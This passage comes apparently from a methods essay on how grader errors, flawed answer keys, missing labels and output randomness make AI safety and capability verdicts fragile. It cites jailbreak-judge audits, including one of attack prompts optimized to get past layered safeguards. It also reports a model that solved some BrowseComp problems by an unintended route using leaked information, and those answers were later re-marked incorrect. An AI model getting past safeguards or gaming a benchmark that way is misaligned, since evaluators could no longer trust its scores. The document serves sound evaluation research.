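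This is *differential error*, a grading error whose rate differs between the models compared. If a testing setup rejected all correct solutions at these two rates, and two models each correctly solved 100 tasks, one would score about 66 and the other about 97. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the first model would wrongly look much safer. Nafis's rates apply only to copies of the developer's fix, and most other recorded failures seem to be real. In a random sample of these other failures from the worst-affected model configurations, 147 of the 152 that gave a clear result failed again.

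Differential error can overturn a comparison at much lower rates. In the invented safety test, the grader recorded 15 failures by A. If it had missed two more, on items that both models seemed to pass, it would have caught 88% of A's failures, and the result would no longer be significant. If it had also missed four failures by B, again on items that both seemed to pass, it would have caught 87% of B's failures, almost the same share. The corrected discordant counts would then be 7 and 21, with a p-value of 0.013, slightly stronger evidence for A than the original labels gave. An overall error rate doesn't show which of these situations applies, so the evaluator has to audit the grader on each model separately.

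### Removing items instead of relabelling them

Researchers have also counted how many data points they must delete to change a ranking. In the invented test, changing the ranking takes more deletions than corrections.

| Change | Smallest number that removes significance | Only A fails, only B fails | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an answer key | 1 | 6, 16 | 0.052 |
| Relabel a response | 2 | 7, 17 | 0.064 |
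| Remove an item | 3 | 5, 14 | 0.064 |

Removing an item takes away evidence for A, whereas relabelling it can also add evidence for B. The removal count shows how much the result depends on which items are in the test, even if every label is correct. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) applies the same idea to whole datasets. One of the checks behind its fragility rate is the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of a benchmark's datasets whose removal would reverse the order of two models.

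In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied how removing votes affects rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model, and the difference between two models' scores determines how likely one is to beat the other. Dropping 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough to change the top model. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, changing the top model required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%). The paper's conference slides include a rule of thumb from earlier work that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it.

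Trying every possible set of votes would take too long, so Huang and colleagues used an approximation to find the most influential votes. They then removed those votes and recalculated the scores exactly. Removing the two Arena votes does change the ranking, but for larger counts such as 92, a smaller set that the approximation missed might also be enough.

These numbers do not convert neatly into relabelling counts. To a first approximation, changing a model's loss to a win raises its score 1/p times as much as dropping the loss, where p is the model's chance of winning that vote under Bradley–Terry. The ratio is 2 for an even match and about 1.1 for a match the model had a 90% chance of winning. Both of the dropped Arena votes were upsets, in which one of the strongest models lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, so reversing them would have had only slightly more effect than dropping them.

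Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert judges and well-designed questions. That may be part of the explanation, but they also found that models with closer scores tend to change places more easily. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, while on MT-bench they were GPT-4 and Claude-v1. In a near tie, one would expect a count as low as 2 out of 57,477 votes even if every vote were accurate.

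## How often are graded items mislabelled, and in which direction?

A relabelling count of 2 is worrying if the grader mislabels one item in ten, but reassuring if it mislabels one in ten thousand. Published error rates range from about 5% of labels to nearly half, depending on the grader and the responses it labels.

A pass may be wrong if the grader missed unsafe responses in a behaviour test or rejected correct solutions in a dangerous-capability test. A fail may be wrong if the grader flagged safe responses in the first kind of test or accepted wrong solutions in the second. Someone relying on a pass in a behaviour test should therefore check the grader's recall first, and someone disputing a fail should check its precision.

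### Four graders on the same responses

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four graders on 596 responses to harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as the truth. One grader was the HarmBench classifier, a language model trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose language models asked whether each response complied with the request. Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the responses were unsafe, which makes it possible to work out each grader's errors.

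| Grader | Precision | Recall | Unsafe responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Share labelled unsafe (true share 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 7 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 95 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 223 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 254 | 2 | 3% |

Most of the classifier's mistakes were false alarms, so a pass based on its labels is more trustworthy than a fail. The general-purpose models mostly made the opposite mistake, labelling unsafe responses as safe. If the rule allowed 5% unsafe responses, the smallest of these models would pass a set in which nearly half the responses were unsafe. Its precision of 0.889 doesn't reflect this, because precision is calculated only from the responses a grader flags.

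These rates may not apply elsewhere. The HarmBench developers had assembled the 596 responses to validate their own classifier, and Gao did not tune the instructions given to the other graders. Precision also depends on how many responses are unsafe. The classifier flagged 52 of 326 harmless responses, or 16%. At that rate, if only ten of 1,000 responses were unsafe, it would wrongly flag about 158 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to about 6%. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1% would then fail a 5% limit by a wide margin. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a safer model would give more plain refusals, which are easier to label.

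Some graders do much better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the graders needed a language model, and all five used the same one. One set contained 330 responses, none of them an outright refusal, and people had labelled 73 as unsafe. The best grader, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It made 16 mistakes (ten false alarms and six misses), while a grader that asked for a single overall verdict made 48 (30 false alarms and 18 misses). On the other set, of 400 responses, JADES disagreed with the human labels 7.7% of the time. The HarmBench classifier disagreed 11.7% of the time, close to the 9.9% in Gao's test.

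### Responses that one grader had already flagged

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found far more false alarms. They tried to elicit harmful responses from four open-weight models, ran an automatic grader over the results, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that the grader had flagged. The human labellers rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so the grader's precision on this set was about 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.)

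Four other graders, including the HarmBench classifier, did little better than guessing on these responses. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Graders would probably do better in ordinary evaluations, because this set contained only responses that the first grader had flagged, which left out the plain refusals that graders usually label correctly. It also left out any unsafe responses that the first grader had missed, so the audit measures that grader's mistaken fails but not its mistaken passes.

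False alarms also accumulate when an evaluator makes many attempts per item and counts the item as unsafe if the grader flags any of them. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, an item with 30 harmless responses has a 26% chance of being counted as unsafe.

The audit also contains signs of differential error. On responses to unmodified harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. That gap is smaller than the one in the program-repair archive (33.5% against 2.5%), but it could still distort a close comparison.

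A second grader is less of a safeguard than it seems, because graders tend to make the same mistakes. One of the four graders was right on only 17% of the responses that the other three all mislabelled. On several kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously on labels that consistently differed from the human ones.

### A grader that never finds a compliant answer

A grader can have a respectable agreement rate and still miss unsafe responses. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasive answers, compliant answers and gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of them compliant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Bin Safi used as a reference but did not treat as ground truth, labelled 128 compliant, and Claude Opus 5 labelled 179 compliant.

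Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the responses, because most of them were refusals. A grader that called everything a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.45. Such gaps between raw agreement and kappa are common. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model graders on a set of expert preferences and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points for every grader.

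Suppose a model passes if at most 5% of its responses are compliant. With no compliant labels among 900 responses, it would pass with an R of 46, which looks very secure. But by the reference grader's count, Llama-3.1-8B had mislabelled 128 compliant answers, 96 as evasive and 32 as refusals, so every correction would raise the compliance rate and threaten the pass.

Two other graders of similar size had the same fault to a lesser degree. On another set of 900 responses, the share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across the eight graders. Even without the three faulty graders, the highest share was twice the lowest. Bin Safi tested only a four-way choice, and the graders may have labelled some responses "evasive" that they would have labelled compliant under a simpler scheme. But two of Gao's small models also missed most unsafe responses when they only had to answer yes or no.

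Other graders use text-matching rules, such as a search for refusal phrases. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared the mostly rule-based graders in Garak, a program that scans models for weaknesses, with a language-model grader. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 categories, and on more than half in six. When two graders disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the rate of disagreement. In the worst category they disagreed on 97% of responses, so at least one of them had an error rate of 48% or more. Erez and colleagues estimated that Garak's graders were 72% accurate and the language model 89%, measured mainly against a third model rather than against people.

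### Unstable labels and wrong labels

A grader can also label the same response differently on different runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare a pair of answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts went against its own majority for that question. At that rate, a single run over 100 such items would differ from the majority verdicts on about 14. Two runs would differ from each other on 14 to 24, depending on how evenly the inconsistency is spread across items.

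The instability varied widely between questions. The median question had a rate of 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but more than a quarter of the questions exceeded 20%. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' output reduced the average rate to 2.8% for one and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan had chosen pairs for their similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Labels of "safe" and "unsafe" are probably steadier when most responses are clear refusals.

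A grader can be wrong more often than it changes its verdict, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had a small language model score 300 responses three times each. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of them, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with human ratings and were on average 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Norman and colleagues found two graders that almost always repeated their verdicts yet strongly favoured answers in one position over the other.

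Instability is also not a lower bound on the error in an evaluation's final labels. Suppose a grader flags each unsafe response in 80% of runs. If the evaluator grades every response many times and takes the majority label, nearly all the final labels for unsafe responses will be right, even though a fifth of the individual gradings disagree with them.

The relation is closer if the evaluator grades each response only once. When each item has one true label out of two possible ones, the expected error rate of a single run is at least the share of gradings that disagree with the majority. Those gradings are the errors if the majority is right, and there are even more errors if it is wrong. But more labels can change between two runs than are wrong in either run. In the example, each run mislabels about 20% of the unsafe responses, while two runs differ on about 32% of them.

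Unstable labels may have little effect on a total. When Bin Safi's reference grader labelled 900 responses three times, its labels disagreed on 12.1% of them. But most changes cancelled out, so the share labelled compliant stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%, a range of about four responses. Regrading alone could therefore overturn a verdict with an R of 2 or 3, but probably not one with an R of 20. A grader that consistently misses unsafe responses is more dangerous because its errors are all in the same direction.

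### Errors in answer keys and test items

Tests of capability usually rely on an answer key or a script, which can be wrong. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes research suggesting that up to one in twenty benchmark items has a serious flaw. In one case, the correct answer was "$5", and the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, reports that the model's developers removed 3,634 of 69,168 test items (5.3%) after an audit, about half of them because the answer key was wrong. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in one benchmark to 18.2% in a medical one.

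Auditors rarely check every item by hand. They usually review only the items flagged by suspicious patterns in models' answers. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the others. This screening can miss mistakes that favour the models. In the Arabic audit, it could not detect a flaw in an item on which all the selected models were marked correct. Such audits are therefore better at finding correct answers marked wrong than wrong answers marked correct.

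Errors of this kind matter most on difficult tests. As models improve, faulty items make up a growing share of the ones they still fail. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting flawed questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, raised models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a larger average increase of 46 points after corrections to three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources. Experts attributed 148 of the 152 cases they audited to the benchmark or the grader, and four to the model. A developer who had used the original scores to argue that a model lacked advanced physics skills would have been wrong.

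Similar faults affect a benchmark that developers have used for safety thresholds. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software tasks, chosen because one of the company's models did not solve them consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that rejected working solutions or checked for things the task had not mentioned. The rate across all 500 is probably lower, but the 82 flawed tasks already make up 16% of the benchmark.

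Such faults could affect Claude Opus 4.5's near miss on 45 hard problems from this benchmark, which has an R of 2. The 59.4% figure does not apply to those problems, because OpenAI and Anthropic selected theirs differently, and a solution that fails a flawed test may still be wrong. OpenAI also found a source of error in the other direction. Every frontier model it checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from its training data, so some "solved" labels may reflect memory rather than skill.

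OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were also broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports faults in both directions. Some tests reject correct solutions by demanding details the task never specified, while others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. Human engineers considered insufficient checking the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks; the figure was 4.1% in an automated review. OpenAI notes that such scores inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

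### A published score revised by nine labels

Developers sometimes change labels after publishing a result. Anthropic released the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 and added a changelog on 6 March. An improved detection system had found nine more BrowseComp problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic re-marked all nine as incorrect, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. BrowseComp is a capability benchmark that measures how well a model finds information on the web, and the revision did not overturn a safety verdict.

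The objection was to how the model had reached its answers, not to the answer key, so whether the original labels were wrong depends on what "solved" should mean. Anthropic did not rerun the nine problems. In a separate BrowseComp test with several agents working together, it reran 11 flagged problems after removing the leaked information, and five were still answered correctly. Some of the nine might also have been answered correctly in a rerun, in which case the revised score is slightly too low.

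Changing nine labels lowered the score by 0.71 percentage points, which implies a test of nearly 1,300 items, so each label had little effect. In a dangerous-capability test with a result near the threshold, re-marking nine solved problems as unsolved could turn a fail into a pass, but not a pass into a fail.

### How far human labels can serve as truth

Nearly all of these error rates treat human labels as correct, but people also disagree with each other. Schwinn and colleagues checked 90 of their hired labellers' decisions on whether a response was harmful and agreed with 95% of them. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of people agreed on 85.0% of the responses in one small sample and 78.9% in another, although they had six categories to choose from. Because human labels can be disputed, Mu reports "agreement" with them rather than correctness.

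Expert review does not catch every flawed item. Three software experts reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified before the benchmark was published, to exclude unfair tests and unclear descriptions. The 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI later found had all passed that review.

Some disagreements are about definitions. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to judge whether a model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. A labeller who judged only real-world danger would call some of those responses safe. In Bin Safi's study, some models answered a harmful request by explaining how to protect against the harm. Counting those answers as evasive instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

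Human labels are still the best available check on a grader that misses most unsafe responses. People who reviewed a sample of Bin Safi's responses labelled about 28% compliant. The reference grader labelled 15% of the same items compliant, and Llama-3.1-8B labelled none compliant in the full set. No plausible amount of human disagreement would explain a gap that large. Human labels are much less decisive when R is small. In the invented 150-prompt test, two labellers who agree on 95% of items would disagree on seven or eight responses, and changing two labels is enough to overturn the pass.

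## Does grading error behave like the loss of patients?

Grading error differs from the loss of patients in most respects. An investigator who has lost 20 patients knows who they are and that at most 20 outcomes are missing. An evaluator with 1,000 labels may have no missing outcomes, yet any label could be wrong. Readers of trials compare the fragility index with the number of missing outcomes. If an evaluator with no missing outcomes did the same with R, every verdict would look secure because R would be compared with zero.

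| | Loss of patients | Grading error |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes are affected | Known, because the trial has a list of them | Unknown, because a wrong label looks like a right one |
| Largest possible number | The number of patients lost | The number of items, unless an audit sets a lower limit |
| Recovery | Rarely possible | Usually possible, by grading the stored response again |
| Dependence on the arm | Possible, as when a drug's side effects drive patients away | Possible, as when a grader makes more mistakes on one model |
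| Grouping | Patients mostly leave one at a time | One faulty rule can mislabel dozens of items |
| Effect on the counts | Finding a patient adds one to an arm | Correcting a label switches an outcome |

The evaluator has the advantage in the last row because R and grading errors are both counted in switched labels, whereas the trial index and the number of patients lost are in different units.

### Stored responses can be graded again

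Investigators can sometimes trace lost patients. In the blood pressure trial they made home visits, but 11 patients remained lost to follow-up. An evaluator who has kept the model's responses can re-examine every one.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built language-model scanners to do this for long, multi-step tasks in which a model uses software tools. The scanners look for four kinds of flaw: an answer the model could find without doing the task, a broken tool, a task the model could pass by guessing, and an unclear answer format that gets correct solutions marked wrong. They found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would have been unlikely to find by reading transcripts at random. They also missed some problems, and their accuracy varied widely between benchmarks.

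Mohl and colleagues also worked out how many transcripts a reviewer must read to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. If the reviewer notices 80% of flaws, 75 transcripts with no flaws found are enough, because a flaw rate of 5% or more would produce that result less than 5% of the time. A scanner that notices half of the flaws needs about 120. Reading these transcripts takes less work than tracing patients. But ruling out a 5% rate in a test of 1,000 items still leaves room for almost 50 flawed items, which is more than most of the values of R calculated so far.

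Because graders tend to repeat their own mistakes, grading again helps only with a person, a different grader or a corrected rubric.

### One faulty rule can change many labels

R counts labels as if each could be wrong independently of the others. That is reasonable for errors a human reviewer makes when tired, but not for errors caused by a mistake in the instructions, which can affect many labels at once.

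Suppose a model passes a test of 1,000 prompts if at most 60 responses are unsafe, and the grader labels 40 unsafe. Relabelling 21 safe responses as unsafe would overturn the pass, so R is 21. If each of the 960 safe labels independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about ten are wrong on average, and the chance that 21 or more are wrong is about 1 in 1,000. Suppose instead that 24 clauses in the rubric each decide 40 of the safe labels, and that each clause independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong labels is the same, but a single wrong clause would raise the number of unsafe responses to 80 and overturn the pass. The chance of at least one wrong clause is 21%.

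Real graders do differ in this wholesale way. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system for building benchmarks automatically, in which two language models from different companies graded the same AI agents. They ranked the agents identically, but one gave scores about 11.5 points higher than the other. On a 150-item test, a shift of that size equals about 17 labels. It might not change a comparison between models, because it affects both, but it could change a verdict against a fixed threshold. The paper recommends recalibrating the threshold whenever the grader changes.

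Adding items does not remove a judge's consistent grading errors. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance in benchmark scores into parts due to the scenario, the model's response and the judge. For a single graded response on MT-Bench, the scenario contributes the most variance. For the benchmark score as a whole, consistent differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance. Averaging over many scenarios shrinks the variance due to scenarios and responses, but it does not correct a judge that is consistently too lenient.

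The grader in Bin Safi's study that never used the label "compliant" is a more extreme case. Its R of 46 would have counted 46 separate mistakes, but the grader made more than 100 mistakes through a single failure to recognize one kind of answer.

Patients can also leave in groups, for instance if a hospital withdraws from a trial. But investigators would know about the withdrawal, whereas a faulty grading clause causes no missing data.

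### Some AI evaluations do have missing outcomes

Graders sometimes fail to return a label. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on an open-weight chat model, using 100 harmful requests and prompts optimized to get past each safeguard. A language model graded the responses but refused to grade 240 of the 8,003, apparently because of what it had to read. None of the 240 was a refusal by the chat model, and they were about as long as the responses the grader scored.

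Only 3% of the labels were missing, but they were concentrated where the safeguards had failed. The strongest attack accounted for 197 of them, and a second grader from another developer judged 152 of these successful. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted the grader's refusals as safe responses, they would have understated the attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each affected safeguard. The number of missing labels also differed by arm. Under this attack, the safeguard that blocked nearly everything had none, while each of the others had between 25 and 33.

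As with lost patients, the evaluator can list these items, and their number is capped. Unlike the outcomes of lost patients, the responses still exist, and the second grader labelled all 240. Those labels are still uncertain, because a human annotator agreed with the second grader on 77% of the 197 items from the strongest attack.

One of the safeguards shows how much missing labels can affect a comparison. It sends the model several slightly garbled copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the responses. With all the labels filled in, the attack succeeded 74% of the time without a safeguard and 65% of the time with this one. In 300 paired attempts, 43 succeeded only without it and 15 only with it, for a p-value of 0.0003. If the attempts are treated as independent, R is 11, which seems comfortable. But 53 of the labels behind the comparison had been missing. If all the missing labels without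 the safeguard were "safe" and all those with it were "unsafe", the success rates would be 66% and 67%, and the benefit would disappear. This extreme case is unlikely, since the second grader judged most of the missing responses to be unsafe in both conditions. Still, R alone leaves out an uncertainty that Alotaibi and Ahmed could state as a range.

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Portuguese-language model, the grader refused to score two of the six items in a safety category, whatever the response. The published average therefore covered only four items, with no indication that two were missing. The same two were missing for every model, so the gap did not directly favour any of them, but it removed the items that the grader treated as most sensitive. The report recommends recording how often the grader refuses each item. Bin Safi similarly kept unreadable grader outputs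 in a separate category.

Tests of capability more often lose outcomes because the software fails. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results from running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with different limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks ended in an infrastructure error, compared with 0.5% with no limits. Tripling the strictest limits cut the errors to 2.1% without clearly changing the score, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Within that range, the usual practice of counting a crash as "not solved" did little harm. Removing the limits altogether raised the score by almost four more percentage points, while the error rate fell by only 1.6 points. The extra resources let the model use approaches that had not been possible before, so most of this rise reflects a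 change in the test rather than the recovery of missing outcomes.

Scoring a crashed run as a failure can only lower a capability score, so in a test for dangerous capabilities it favours a pass. Unlike a trial investigator who has lost track of a patient, the evaluator can run the task again, but the new attempt does not show how the lost one would have ended.

Evaluators sometimes don't run every task in a test. According to Epoch AI, a research group, infrastructure problems kept OpenAI from running 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. Those 23 tasks could move a score on the full set by up to 4.6 percentage points. Refusals can also hide a model's ability. Mohl and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had declined about 30% of its tasks.

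### A trial with both kinds of uncertainty

The trial index itself applies when an evaluation is a randomized trial with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, run by the research organization Active Site. It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which used harmless materials and together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the safety classifiers turned off.

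The main outcome was success at all three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved, compared with five of the 76 without (p = 0.759). The clearest sign that AI helped was in cell culture, where participants had to keep human cells alive and growing through three transfers to fresh dishes.

Twenty-five people (13 from the AI group and 12 from the internet group) left early or attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions. The cell-culture result depends on how the analysis counts them.

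| Treatment of the 25 | With AI | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 0.025 |
| Included with the results they achieved | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 0.059 |
| Those without a success assumed to match the people who stayed | 62 of 77 | 48 of 76 | 0.013 |

The first two rows are from the trial. The success rates in the second row imply that four of the 25 had already succeeded, two in each group. The third row is hypothetical and shows the result if the remaining 21 had succeeded at the same rate as the people in their own group who stayed.

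The trial used a one-sided test for a benefit from AI, with a threshold of 0.05. With this test, the exact fragility index of the first row is 2. One more success in the internet group raises the p-value to 0.038, and a second raises it to 0.056. No single change in either group is enough to overturn the result. Under the usual two-sided test, the p-value is already 0.0504, so the index is 0.

An index of 2 is far below 25, so a reader who followed the usual advice would be wary, in this case rightly. Including the 25 removed the significance because it added 21 people without a success, 11 in the AI group and 10 in the other, which reduced the gap between the groups from 17.2 percentage points to 13.6. The new result is at least as fragile as the old one. Its reverse index is 1, because one more success in the AI group would bring the p-value back down to 0.041.

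The same comparison is misleading for the main outcome. The reverse index is 6, again well below 25, but reaching significance with six changes requires turning all five successes in the internet group into failures, and those five people had stayed in the study. If only the dropouts' results could change, reaching significance would require nine of the 13 dropouts in the AI group to have completed a sequence that four of the other 64 people in that group completed. The result would almost certainly still not have been significant if everyone had stayed. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished the sequence.

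It is debatable whether these outcomes were missing, since Hong and colleagues knew that the 21 had not succeeded by the time they stopped. If the question is how much access to AI helps a group of novices, some of whom will give up, then not succeeding is their outcome and the second row is the right one. Hong and colleagues had also planned that as their main analysis. If the question is how much AI helps people who persist, what the 21 would have done is unknown. The first row leaves them out, but randomization no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are alike. When Hong and colleagues analysed how long participants took, they treated people who left as censored. The one-sided p-value for cell culture was then 0.012, although that test also takes account of the AI group's faster progress.

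The index of 2 measures sensitivity to wrong labels, which are the less likely kind of error in this task. An automated counter measured the cells, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. The cell-culture result was also one of several that Hong and colleagues tested without correcting for multiple comparisons. Neither the index nor the number of dropouts reflects this further reason for caution.

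Another of the five tasks shows that a trial can also have grouped changes. Participants had to produce a harmless virus at a minimum concentration. After the study ended, but before anyone analysing it knew who was in which group, the researchers cut that minimum to a fifth of its original value because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach it. The decision was reasonable, but it applied to everyone at once, so an index that changes one person at a time cannot represent it.

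### The model may respond differently next time

Even if no label is wrong or missing, running the model again can change some of the responses, and the labels with them.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, 20 times each, varying the randomness in word choice. A grader sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. With only two labels, the average was 11% if partial answers counted as safe and 18% if they counted as unsafe. Even with the deliberate randomness turned off, 5% to 12% of the requests received different labels over five runs, because small numerical differences in the computation can change which word the model produces.

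Part of that variation comes from the grader. Larsen isolated this part by looking at requests for which all five responses were identical, character for character, so any difference in the labels must have come from the grader. The labels differed for 1 of 643 such requests with a Llama model and 9 of 154 with a Qwen model. A grader with a low rate of noise on one model may therefore have a higher rate on another.

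Alotaibi and Ahmed separated the two sources of variation for a complete attack. When they graded the same responses twice, taking the majority of several gradings each time, the two sets of labels correlated at 0.926. When they repeated the whole attack on the unprotected model, the correlation was only 0.620. Each repetition also searched for new attack prompts, so the lower correlation reflects more than the model's own variation. In a narrower check, they sent the same 700 prompts again with the deliberate randomness turned off, and 6.3% of the responses changed.

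*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) also found that generating new responses caused more variance in the score than regrading the old ones, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1. This is consistent with the large effect of the judge in *CyclicJudge*, because running the same judge twice usually changes scores little, while replacing it with another can change every score.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, or 11 to 30 tasks, depending on which run they picked. Neighbours on the leaderboard typically differ by only one task.

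If the evaluator takes one response per item, a confidence bound already allows for this variation between runs, because its calculation treats each result as a random draw. With 500 independent tasks and a score near 50%, this gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which also covers the chance involved in choosing the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs on the same tasks, with the deliberate randomness turned off.

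R makes no such allowance, and it does not measure how likely a second run is to reverse the verdict. In the invented 150-prompt test, the model passes with six unsafe responses and would fail with eight, so R is 2 however the unsafe responses arise. If the model gives unsafe responses to the same six prompts every time, a second run will always pass. But if every prompt has a 4% chance of an unsafe response, a second run will fail about 25% of the time, even with no grading errors.

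## How should the count be reported together with the grader's error rate?

Two passes can both have an R of 3 even though one is almost certainly right and the other almost certainly wrong, because R does not measure how many unsafe responses the grader missed.

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 prompts to a model and the grader labels two of the responses unsafe. The model passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its unsafe rate is at most 1%. With 1,000 items, that rule allows up to four unsafe labels, so R is 3. If both unsafe labels are right, correcting the grader's errors would turn the pass into a fail only if the grader missed at least three unsafe responses.

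### How likely is it that the grader missed three?

The evaluator can estimate this from the grader's recall, *r*, with some simplifying assumptions. The grader catches each unsafe response independently with probability *r* and never flags a harmless one. Before seeing the labels, the evaluator considers every possible number of unsafe responses equally likely, which statisticians call a flat prior. If the grader flagged *k* responses, the probability that it missed exactly *m* others is then

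C(*m* + *k*, *k*) × *r*^(*k* + 1) × (1 − *r*)^*m*,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. This is a negative binomial distribution. With two flags, it is also the distribution of the number of tails before the third head when a coin lands heads with probability *r*. The chance of three or more misses is

1 − *r*³ × [1 + 3(1 − *r*) + 6(1 − *r*)²].

The recall figures below are those of the four graders in Gao's test.

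| Grader | Recall | Average number missed | Chance of three or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 14 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 48 | 99.8% |

Every row has *n* = 1,000, *k* = 2 and R = 3, so a reader who saw only those numbers could not tell the rows apart.

The percentages depend on the assumptions. The flat prior is pessimistic if similar models have rarely given unsafe responses. An evaluator who expected about two unsafe responses per 1,000, with Poisson variation around that average, would get 3.5% for Phi-3.5-mini instead of 24%.

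Misses with a common cause matter more when the grader is good. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that this model phrases its unsafe answers in a way the HarmBench classifier rarely recognizes, giving the classifier a recall of 0.06 on them. The chance of three or more misses then rises from 0.02% to about 5%, and nearly all of that 5% comes from this possibility.

False alarms make the pass harder to overturn. If one of the two flags is wrong, correct labels would overturn the pass only if the grader missed at least four unsafe responses, and if both are wrong, at least five. Phi-3.5-mini's precision in Gao's test was 0.81. If each of its flags has that chance of being right, the chance that correct labels would overturn the pass falls from 24% to about 17%.

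The false-alarm rate can also show whether error rates borrowed from another test apply. At the 16% false-alarm rate measured in that test, the HarmBench classifier would have flagged about 160 of these 1,000 responses, so a count of only two is implausible. Its false-alarm rate on this model's responses must be lower, and its recall may differ too, so an evaluator needs to measure recall on responses from the model under test.

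### Correcting the unsafe rate

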